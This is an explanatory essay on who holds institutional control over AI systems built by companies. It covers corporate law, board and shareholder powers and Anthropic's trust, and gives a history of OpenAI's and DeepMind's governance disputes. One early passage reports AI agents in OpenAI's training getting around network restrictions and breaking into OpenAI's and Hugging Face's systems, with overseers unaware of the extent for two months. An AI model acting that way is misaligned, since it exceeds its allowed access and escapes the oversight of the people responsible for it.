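# Who controls a powerful AI system built by a company

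## What it means to control a company's AI system

Private companies build the most capable AI systems, and several are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are among the leaders. If one of these companies succeeded, who would control the superintelligence?

People who ask who controls a company's AI system can mean two things. Some want to know who controls the company, and so decides whether it trains, releases, restricts or switches off the system. Others want to know whether the company, whoever runs it, could control the system at all. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls the first institutional control and the second technical control. Technical control exists if someone can monitor, constrain or stop the system.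 Institutional control exists if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should do so.

Control here means institutional control. Whether humans could control a superintelligent system at all is a separate, unsolved problem. If they can't, company law matters much less, because a right to order a shutdown is of little use if nobody can carry out the order.

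The two problems do overlap, mostly where information is lacking. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and testing got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. For about two months, the people with authority to stop the agents did not know the extent of the breaches.

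It matters who these people are because they could hold a lot of power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI that companies use internally, says that a company with advanced AI for its own use might acquire the kinds of intelligence analysis and cyberweapons that only states have had, without the democratic checks that states have. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, has said he backed it out of a similar worry, to offset Google's hold on AI. By 2017 the founders were arguing over which of them should control OpenAI.

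### Shareholders and the board

Seven groups have some power over a company's AI system: shareholders, directors, executives, staff with access to the model, data centre owners, customers and governments. Some can act on their own, while others can only impose consequences for someone else's decision.

Shareholders have less direct power than most people suppose. American company law is largely state law, and Delaware's matters most here because Anthropic and Meta are both chartered there. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. Shareholders elect the directors, for one-year terms unless the company has staggered them, as the Delaware Court of Chancery noted in *Roven v. Cotter*. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason. Shareholders must also approve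 a few fundamental acts, such as changes to the charter, according to the legal text *Functions And Powers Of Directors*.

Shareholders cannot order the company to release a model or hold one back. Open Casebook, a law-school text, states that shareholders do not run the business and that every state has a rule like Delaware's. Shareholders can only threaten to campaign against directors, sell their shares, refuse to put in more money or, in some cases, sue.

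The board can directly appoint and dismiss the chief executive, set the strategy and forbid a release. Unless the charter or bylaws require more, a majority of the directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so if only four members of a seven-person board attend a meeting, three of them can bind the company.

Courts rarely interfere with a board's decisions. *The Delaware Way*, Delaware's own guide to its company law, sets out the "business judgment rule", under which judges will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no conflicting interest and they act in good faith and with due care. A breach of the duty of care generally means gross negligence, and the company's charter can free directors from paying damages for it. The duty of loyalty is stricter. Directors may not enrich themselves at the company's expense or have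 it break the law to make a profit. A board is therefore fairly safe in court whether it delays an AI model and loses money or releases the model after looking carefully at the same evidence.

### Companies with a purpose besides profit

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the directors' decisions ultimately serve the shareholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI turned its commercial operations into one in October 2025.

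The legal test for the directors' duty to balance is easy to meet. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors satisfy the duty if they are informed and disinterested and do not decide something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". No Delaware court had ruled directly on these duties until 29 July 2026, in a case about a private PBC that needed money. A financing deal would raise two existing investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal, mainly because they thought it had not properly checked the market for better offers.

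The judge dismissed the claims, as Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). When directors sell control of an ordinary company, they must get the best value reasonably available for shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the three interests even in such a sale. The board of an AI company that is a PBC could therefore presumably turn down the highest bidder on grounds of safety. The ruling would not require it to do so, and the rules on who may sue a board that balances the interests badly favour large shareholders.

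A nonprofit has no owners. It may have members, but nobody holds shares in it, so nobody has a financial reason to watch the directors. That job falls to the state's attorney general. The important case is OpenAI, whose nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the commercial company but can appoint and remove all of its directors, under terms that California's attorney general secured in a memorandum with the company. The nonprofit's safety committee can also halt a release, even of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). In April 2025, critics who feared that OpenAI would separate its commercial company from the nonprofit wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to The Elysian, an online magazine.

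Lawyers disagree about whether giving directors this much freedom is wise. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards unusual discretion to counter the pressure for profit, according to *Developments in the Law*, a *Harvard Law Review* survey of AI. The usual worry is that the boards will give in to that pressure anyway. Governance Intelligence, a trade publication, describes a paper about the opposite worry, called "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would guard the brand's social mission. That board largely chose its own successors, and the arrangement eventually broke down. Directors whom investors cannot remove may resist a bad commercial decision, but they may also overreach, and then it is hard to say who could correct them.

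### How votes part from ownership

Delaware companies can give every share one vote, but they can also issue dual-class shares, some of which carry more votes than others. A founder who holds the shares with more votes can own a small part of the company and still choose the board.

Say a company has N shares. The founder holds a fraction s of them, each with k votes, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. The founder then has ksN votes and the others have (1 − s)N. Dividing the founder's votes by the total, N cancels, and the founder's share of the vote is

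ks / (ks + 1 − s).

With s = 13.5% and k = 10, the formula gives 1.35 / (1.35 + 0.865), or about 61%. These are roughly the figures for Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive. In its proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before the annual meeting, Meta (2026) put his voting power at 60.8%. The formula's result is slightly higher because a few of his shares carry one vote and other people hold a few of the ten-vote shares.

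The founder has a majority whenever ks is greater than 1 − s, or equivalently, when s is greater than 1/(k + 1). With ten votes a share, the threshold is about 9.1% of the company. With twenty, it is under 5%. A founder can therefore raise a lot of money by selling shares and still keep a majority. On the 2026 figures, Meta could increase its total number of shares by nearly half, selling only one-vote shares to other people, before Zuckerberg lost his majority.

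Meta warns buyers of its ordinary shares that the founder's control limits their influence, in a statement quoted by ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors. At Meta's 2026 annual meeting, for example, a shareholder proposal against the dual-class structure got 26.5% of the vote. The newsletter *Meta AGM Results* calculated that support was 85.2% without Zuckerberg's votes, assuming he had cast them all against the proposal.

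A charter can separate votes from money even more sharply by giving one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. Only holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic did this with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees hold a special class of stock with a very small financial claim and the power to elect directors. By November 2026 the trustees could choose four of the seven directors. A founder with 61% of the general vote could do nothing about those four seats unless the charter also gave him a way to change the rules.

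### Executives, staff and the model weights

Directors meet occasionally, and executives run the company between meetings. The chief executive can start a training run, hire and fire people, sign contracts and, in most companies, launch a product without asking the board. An executive's leverage over the board is the threat to leave and take other people along.

Executives also control much of what everyone else knows. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, which is reasonable, but a wrong report can mislead them. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that chief executive Sam Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board's review. This was incorrect, and she did not believe he had been telling the truth, Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).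 This is one witness's account, given in a lawsuit against Altman. But if an executive can avoid a review just by telling a colleague that it isn't needed, the review is a weak check, however the procedure is written.

Control of an AI system also depends on who has its model weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. RAND, a research institute, calls the weights an AI organisation's crown jewels and warns that an attacker who got them could abuse the model almost without restraint. Whoever runs a copy can leave out the company's safeguards, such as refusing certain users or logging what they ask. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a thief also does not have the reputation, legal exposure or customers that give a company reasons to be careful.

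Many employees may have access to a model's weights because building a large model takes many teams, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. The paper recommends giving access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it. Restricting access to the weights does not fully protect the know-how behind a model, which is also in code, documents and people's heads. Someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out.

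An employee who copies the weights has practical power but no right to use it. Staff can lawfully resign or refuse to work, and if enough of them do, this can be decisive. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after heavy pressure from investors and a revolt among employees, who had no vote in the matter, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

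### Data centres, customers and governments

Few AI companies own all the computers they use. The owner of a rented data centre can stop supplying computing capacity when the contract allows it, but has no say over which model the company releases. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, so Anthropic rents from a competitor.

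SpaceX and Anthropic can each end their computing deal on 90 days' notice. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has argued that if data centres became scarce, SpaceX could give notice and offer the same capacity at two or three times the price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to pay. Musk replied that the clause works in both directions, since SpaceX would earn less if computing became cheap, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). The contract allows for both outcomes, and which company has more power under it depends on how scarce data centres are at the time. Palihapitiya was assuming that state governments would slow construction. Neither company can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which compared both companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026).

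Customers have whatever control their contracts give them. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises companies that buy AI to negotiate for notice when the seller materially changes a promised protection, a right to have the problem fixed, and, where feasible, a right to end the contract. Customers can enforce such terms, but without them they can only threaten to take their business elsewhere, which gives a large customer some influence.

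Only governments can compel a company to comply. A legislature can prohibit a release, a court can order a company to stop, and an attorney general can attach conditions to a nonprofit's restructuring. But a government's authority ends at its borders, and officials need a legal basis for what they do. Without one, they can only make threats, such as an investigation or the loss of public contracts, and courts can block some of these threats. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that the US Defense Department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

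### One release decision

An invented company, Larkfield, shows how the layers affect each other. Larkfield is a public benefit corporation with seven directors. Its founder is also its chief executive and holds 13.5% of the shares, each carrying ten votes. The company rents data centres for $1 billion a month. It has a new model ready and has promised it to customers for 1 March. In February the safety team finds that the model is much better at breaking into computer networks than anyone expected, and asks for ninety more days of testing. The sales team wants to launch. Sharma describes much the same scene, but adds a finance chief who foresees a shortfall for the quarter.

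The safety team can probably only make recommendations. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses the risks, and the chief executive or a person he designates makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models already being dangerous. Under Larkfield's simpler rules, the founder decides whether to launch.

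The head of safety takes the matter to the board, which votes four to three for the delay. The vote is legally binding, so the founder has to obey it. Shareholders who sued over the lost revenue would very likely fail, because the four directors read the test results, took advice and had nothing personal to gain. The shareholders' case would be even weaker because directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the interests of people whose networks the model could help someone attack.

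The delay may not last, because ninety days of computing will cost Larkfield about $3 billion. Not all of that is wasted, since the same machines can run older models or train the next one, but the revenue meant to pay for them is late. (Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX come to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, so ninety days would cost Anthropic over $9 billion.) If Larkfield is short of cash, it needs money from its investors, who may want a launch date before they pay. The data-centre owner sends its bill without mentioning the model. One customer claims damages for late delivery. Another, a bank, says it is relieved, which helps the four directors a little.

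The founder holds about 61% of the votes, so he can remove the four directors and elect others who prefer March. If trustees elected those four directors, as at Anthropic, he could not do this, and the board's vote would stand for as long as the trustees supported it. He could still threaten to resign. If most of the engineers said they would leave with him, the directors could be left in charge of a company without the people who build its AI system. The engineers might instead side with the safety team, which would weaken his position, and a charter cannot determine in advance which side they will take.

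The government could end the argument if a statute let it forbid the release. Without such a statute, an official can call the founder and hint at an investigation, and the founder can ask his lawyers whether the threat is serious.

A company can prepare for some of this. Sharma recommends that boards write down who can pause a release and who can override the pause, and that the finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before anyone approves a launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and treat a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. Larkfield's board did vote to stop, so this seems a little hard on it, but keeping the delay in place is harder than voting for it, because the founder needs to win only once before the tests are done to end it. If Larkfield then sells access to the model from its own servers, a later board can still withdraw it, but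 not if the company publishes the weights.

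## 2015 to 2018: OpenAI's founders argue over who would control it

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he saw almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, and that if it was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. In June he suggested that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Musk replied, "Agree on all". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's blog posts.

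By November 2015, the plan was for Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever to sit on the board and elect two outsiders to join them. Altman wanted bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI opened that December.

### Google and the nonprofit

Musk has said that OpenAI grew out of his quarrel with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He testified in 2026 that Page had called him a "specieist", roughly someone prejudiced in favour of his own species (Fortune, 2026). His emails from the time are mostly about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

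A nonprofit was supposed to be different from a company because it owed nobody a profit. Musk's draft of the launch announcement described OpenAI as "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". But he had doubts about the structure, and on 20 November 2015 he told Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better, partly because he thought Altman's plan to pay staff in Y Combinator stock made their incentives less clear.

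In OpenAI's first year, Musk argued that everybody should have powerful AI. In April 2016 he wrote that its power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why the founders had created OpenAI. In an interview on 15 September 2016, *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), he said that if anyone had an incredibly powerful AI, "you just don't know who's gonna control that." He worried that its owner might misuse it, or that a dictator or an intelligence agency might steal it from a well-meaning owner.

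The founders had already partly given up on the idea of open research. In January 2016 someone sent Musk an essay that argued against doing AI research openly, and Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that everyone should share the benefits, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". If OpenAI was going to keep its most powerful work to itself, it mattered a great deal who ran it.

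### What Musk asked for in 2017

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI needed far more computing power than its donors were paying for. On 12 July Sutskever told Musk that people could probably build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work) with less than $10 billion of hardware. Musk gave a total of about $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Greg Brockman, another founder and now OpenAI's president, reported after a meeting that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any more. Brockman himself planned for a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit from 2018 and then a "government project", for which he wrote two question marks in place of a date.

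Musk agreed that OpenAI needed a new structure. In a September call, he talked about turning the nonprofit into something "essentially philanthropic" that was also some kind of company, according to notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). The nonprofit would continue in some form. On 15 September, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for this purpose, according to OpenAI (2024). The founders were now mainly arguing over who would control the new company.

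Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk asked for 90% early on and later for less, but that it "always was a majority", according to CTV News' *Musk wanted 90% of OpenAI, Altman says in high-stakes trial*. In texts on 4 September between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between, the figure was 50 to 60%, and Musk had sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about it.

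Musk proposed a board in an email on 13 September. Investors in the first round, mostly Musk himself, would appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would have the other three seats. Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to twelve members, or to sixteen if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". On a board of sixteen, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, the least influence he said he would be comfortable with.

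The others had told Zilis in late August what they wanted in return. According to her notes, they insisted on "an ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. They could accept Musk's control for two or three years if power was distributed after that, whatever happened to the three of them. They also wondered whether he could be overruled if literally everyone else disagreed. They were happy for him to have more control if he spent more time on the company, but not if he spent less. Musk replied to Zilis that this was very annoying and that she should encourage them to go and start a company.

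### The fear of an AGI dictatorship

On 20 September, when they were close to accepting Musk's terms, Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship, so they told Musk it was a "bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator".

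They did not accuse Musk of planning this. He had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, and they seem to have half believed him. But during the talks he had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. For example, he said he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. They worried that he would change his mind as AGI came closer, and under his structure nobody could stop him.

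Musk had told them that their power to leave was their best protection. They disagreed because they thought the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. Musk had a point, since OpenAI's staff got a board decision reversed in November 2023 by threatening to leave. But most of the staff joined that threat, while Musk was talking to only three people in 2017.

Sutskever and Brockman also criticized Altman in the email. They credited him with standing up to Musk, but wrote that they couldn't fully trust his judgement and did not understand why he cared so much about the chief executive title. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that they had not pressed the issue of control because they expected their shares to be worth a lot in two or three years.

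Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said the others could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. The next morning Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

In court, Musk said the others had gone back on an agreement and wanted as much of the company as they could get. Their admission about the shares partly supports this. But in the same email they offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire if that was what it took to work with him. People who only wanted money would be unlikely to offer that.

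### Tesla and Musk's departure

Musk then proposed that Tesla, his electric car company, absorb OpenAI. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, made the best case for this in an email to Musk on 31 January 2018. He wrote that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not seriously compete with Google, and that by continuing to publish its research, it might even be helping Google for free. Tesla, he argued, could pay for the work by selling self-driving cars. Musk forwarded the email and added that Tesla was the only path that "could even hope to hold a candle to Google".

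The merger would have ended OpenAI's nonprofit status, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Testifies That Elon Musk Wanted Control of OpenAI*. Altman was offered a seat on Tesla's board. In September, when Musk was considering buying a chip company through Tesla, Sutskever and Brockman had pointed out that Tesla's duty to earn a return for its shareholders did not fit OpenAI's mission. That objection applied more strongly to merging OpenAI itself with Tesla.

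Musk left in February 2018, telling staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google at "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change.

### Musk's charity and Brockman's journal

When Musk sued years later, he said he had been protecting a charity. Michigan Public's *In court, Elon Musk accuses OpenAI* (2026) reported his testimony that a nonprofit enjoys a "halo effect" and that its founders could not benefit from this and then switch to making money. He said he refused Altman's later offer of shares because it "felt like a bribe".

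Musk's conduct in 2017 and 2018 fits this account poorly. He had a for-profit company registered, asked for most of it, and then proposed giving the whole laboratory to Tesla, a carmaker with shareholders. On the first point, he says he never objected to a for-profit arm as long as "the tail didn't wag the dog" (quoted in Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*). That does not seem to explain the Tesla plan.

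But Musk's lawyers also had Brockman's private journal. In October 2017 Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit, give him two more board seats and promise not to quit for a while. On 6 November Brockman wrote that they couldn't say they were committed, because if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote, "the true answer is that we want him out". He thought it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him. Swift (2026) reported in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* that the entries, made public in January 2026, looked likely to be a major problem for the defence.

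OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted the journal selectively. It wrote that Brockman was working out what it would be dishonest to promise, and that he and Sutskever never made the promise. The fuller text supports this reading of the sentence about lying. It gives OpenAI less support on another line, in which Brockman predicted a nasty fight and added that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". Musk lost the case in May 2026, but the journal is still good evidence that Brockman wanted a for-profit company without Musk and felt uneasy about it. It has little bearing on whether Musk should have controlled that company.

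### Whether Musk's control would have been temporary

Musk told the court that he had wanted control only at the start, and that new investors would then have diluted his stake. Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* quotes him as saying that "initial control would make sense" because he was providing almost all the money. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he compared the expected dilution to Tesla, where his stake had fallen from a majority to about 15%. Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract committing him to give up control in this way.

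The arithmetic supports Musk's argument. If he had owned 55% of the company, his stake would have fallen below half once the company sold other people new shares equal to a little over 10% of the existing ones. A company that needed billions would soon have had to sell more than that. But directors usually decide when to issue shares, and at first he would have appointed most of them. Tesla also fits his argument poorly, because he is still its chief executive with about 15% of the shares.

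The email of 13 September contains a rule about board seats that neither side seems to have emphasized. All but one of the existing directors had to agree to add or remove a director, which meant six votes on the first full board of seven. Any two of Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked every new director and preserved his majority for as long as they kept refusing. On a board of sixteen, two of his four could still have blocked any appointment or removal, though the other twelve directors could have outvoted his appointees on other matters.

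The other three founders could have blocked newcomers too, and a large investor might have insisted on a seat. The plan was also only a sketch by Musk, who wrote that he was "super tired", and lawyers might have changed the rule. Still, the plan relied on him to let his own control lapse. He thought this probably didn't matter, because in his experience a single board vote is almost never decisive. If he was right, he had little need for four seats and the others had little reason to worry about them.

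### One person or a group

Morrow reports in *A subplot of the Musk-Altman trial* that Musk repeatedly told the court he had needed to be in charge early on to make sure people used the technology safely. This argument has some merit. A founder with most of the votes can turn down investors and stop a release without persuading a committee, which can be slow or give in to whoever funds the company. Everyone also knows whom to blame when one person is in charge.

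Giving one person control is risky because everything depends on picking the right person and on that person not changing for the worse. If he is mistaken, nobody can correct him. Altman testified that Musk trusted only himself to make decisions that looked wrong to others but would "turn out to be correct" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). The judge remarked during the trial that plenty of people probably did not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands.

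Altman believed that AGI should not be "under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. That left open how many people should share control and who should choose them. His plan of June 2015 would have left the hard cases to five rich men. Musk's standard in 2016 was stricter. He objected to control by any one company or "small set of individuals", which would have ruled out both Altman's plan and OpenAI's nonprofit board.

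### Death and succession

On 12 May 2026, Altman testified about a "particularly hair-raising moment" in 2017, when the other founders asked Musk what would happen if he died. Musk replied, roughly, that he had not given it much thought but that perhaps he should "pass it to my children", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman was a defendant recalling a conversation from more than eight years earlier. OpenAI had given a similar account in January.

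If the story is true, Musk was roughly describing what would have happened anyway. Shares are property, and they pass to the owner's heirs unless a contract or the company's charter provides otherwise. Musk's first-round shares would have come with the right to appoint four directors, so whoever inherited the shares would presumably have appointed those directors. His children could have ended up controlling an AGI company without anyone having judged them fit to do so.

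Incapacity is more complicated. An owner in a coma still owns his shares, but whoever has legal authority over his affairs votes them. That person might be a relative, a trustee or a lawyer whom nobody at the company chose. The board could appoint a new chief executive, but most of the directors would be people the owner had appointed.

Control by a group is less disrupted by a death than control by one person, because the remaining members can carry on. They still have to fill the empty seat, and if they choose the replacement themselves, a few like-minded people can keep control for decades. Under Musk's rule, two stubborn directors could have left the seat empty. If no single person controls AGI, nobody can inherit that control, but the company still needs people to make decisions and a way to replace them. The other founders never agreed with Musk on how to replace them.

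### Musk's question in 2026

Musk raised the question of control again on 29 April 2026, when he testified about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. "Do you really want Microsoft controlling artificial general intelligence?" he asked, according to Michigan Public. Morrow quotes him as saying "digital superintelligence" instead, so he may have asked the question twice. She adds that Musk's alternative to Microsoft, at least in OpenAI's early days, was to have control himself.

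The day before, he had doubted that anyone could control such a system. He expected AI to be smarter than any human as soon as 2027, and compared it to a very smart child. When the child grows up, "you can't control that child", he said, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but you can instil values such as honesty and integrity. In 2016 he had been more worried about who would use the AI than about the AI itself. If his later view is right, control of the company matters mostly before the system outgrows human control, because whoever controls the company then decides which values the system learns.

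## 2019 to 2022: DeepMind and OpenAI try to limit parent companies and investors

In 2017 OpenAI's founders feared that Demis Hassabis would use DeepMind to become a dictator, but Google had owned DeepMind since 2014. Hassabis and his co-founders spent years trying to limit what Google could do with their work. OpenAI had no owner, but it needed billions of dollars, so in 2019 it began taking money from investors and tried to limit what they could get in return.

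### DeepMind's conditions

Google bought DeepMind on 26 January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders also asked for a ban on military use and an ethics and safety board to make sure nobody abused the technology. Hassabis has said the acquisition agreement ruled out military or intelligence use of any "technology coming out of DeepMind", as Turner recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

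The founders seem to have accepted a lower price to get these terms. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian that Google's offer was not the best one financially, and that DeepMind took it partly because Google promised a neutral board. He added that he did not know the details of the negotiations.

The public learned of the board only through a leak. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to say who was on it or confirm that it had met, although Hassabis had said in January 2016 that DeepMind had convened the board and that its purpose for the time being was to educate its members. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, defended the secrecy, saying that the board was meant for long-term problems and that it was more important to do it well than quickly. Bostrom couldn't think of another small group that had sold itself to a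 large company and set up a way to regulate how the buyer used its inventions.

The board met only once, according to TIME. Google soon replaced it with its AI Principles, a company-wide policy from 2018. Outsiders on a neutral board could at least have objected to Google's plans, but Google wrote the principles itself and could rewrite them. The principles ruled out some weapons work but not military customers. They also let Google build technology that might cause harm if the company concluded that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

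In 2016 DeepMind created an outside board for its projects with British hospitals. The board's members were named, unpaid and free to criticise the company in public. They planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. But DeepMind never did anything similar for its main research.

### The talks about a separate structure

DeepMind's founders also wanted something stronger than a board of advisers. They negotiated with Google for years over an independent legal structure, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. One idea was to use a legal form meant for nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so Google would presumably have lost the right to choose DeepMind's directors,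 though it might have kept a contract to use the research.

In April 2021, Hassabis told his staff on a video call that the talks were over. He said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. These executives worked for the company whose power the founders had wanted to limit, though they might well have caught mistakes.

Two years later DeepMind lost most of its remaining independence from Google. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Google was trying not to fall behind. On 20 April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI team, to form Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said a single team backed by Google's computers would speed up progress. Hassabis, who was to run the new unit, told staff in a message published by Google DeepMind (2023)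 that they needed to work faster and "to simplify the way we make decisions". An independent board would have complicated decisions, since its purpose is to add people who have to agree.

Hassabis ran the merged unit until August 2026, when he gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations without becoming chief executive and reports directly to Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Some DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing its independence. Google denied that power was moving to its Californian headquarters and said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

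The ban on military use of DeepMind's technology no longer applies either. Google has sold cloud software containing the technology to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel. In February 2025, Google removed the language on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles.

### Why DeepMind had little to bargain with

DeepMind was a wholly owned subsidiary of Google, so Google could replace its directors, and there were no other shareholders to vote against Google or sue it. Google also covered DeepMind's large losses. If the founders had left, they would have had to leave the code and trained models behind, because those belonged to DeepMind.

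The 2014 agreement probably gave them little protection either, because a contract is useful only if someone can enforce it and wants to. DeepMind's former shareholders were the most obvious people to do so, but Google had already paid them, and they would have struggled to show that a sale to an army had cost them anything. The founders who stayed were Google's employees, so they would have had to enforce it against their own employer.

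DeepMind's leaders could still threaten to leave, which may be why Google kept negotiating with them for years. But building AGI takes an enormous amount of computing power, which only a few companies have. Perrigo (2025) wrote in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* that this gives Google "more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit".

Ordinary staff had even less leverage. In spring 2024 one employee told TIME that military work "isn't really our decision any more". That May nearly 200 staff, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter calling for an end to military use of DeepMind's technology and a new body to prevent it in future. Three months later Google had done neither, according to four people who spoke to the magazine.

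Google had a reasonable case for refusing DeepMind independence, because it would have kept paying for the research while giving up the right to decide what to do with it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also has to answer to its shareholders, though Google's two founders hold most of the votes.

### OpenAI's capped profit

OpenAI wanted to raise money from investors without giving them this kind of power. On 11 March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a new company that would employ most of its staff. OpenAI (2019) said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance between raising money and serving its mission.

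"LP" stands for limited partnership, a business run by a general partner. The limited partners contribute money or work and share in the returns, but do not manage the business. OpenAI's nonprofit was the general partner, so its board controlled the company. Investors and employees were limited partners.

OpenAI also made it the company's main fiduciary duty, or legal duty of care and loyalty, to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, the laboratory's statement of principles. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. A large purple box at the start of the paperwork warned them of this.

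OpenAI said in its Charter that it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values if this would prevent a race in which safety was hard to prioritise. It added in the announcement that investors might then get less, or nothing. Directors of an ordinary company who gave up a valuable business for such a reason could expect a lawsuit.
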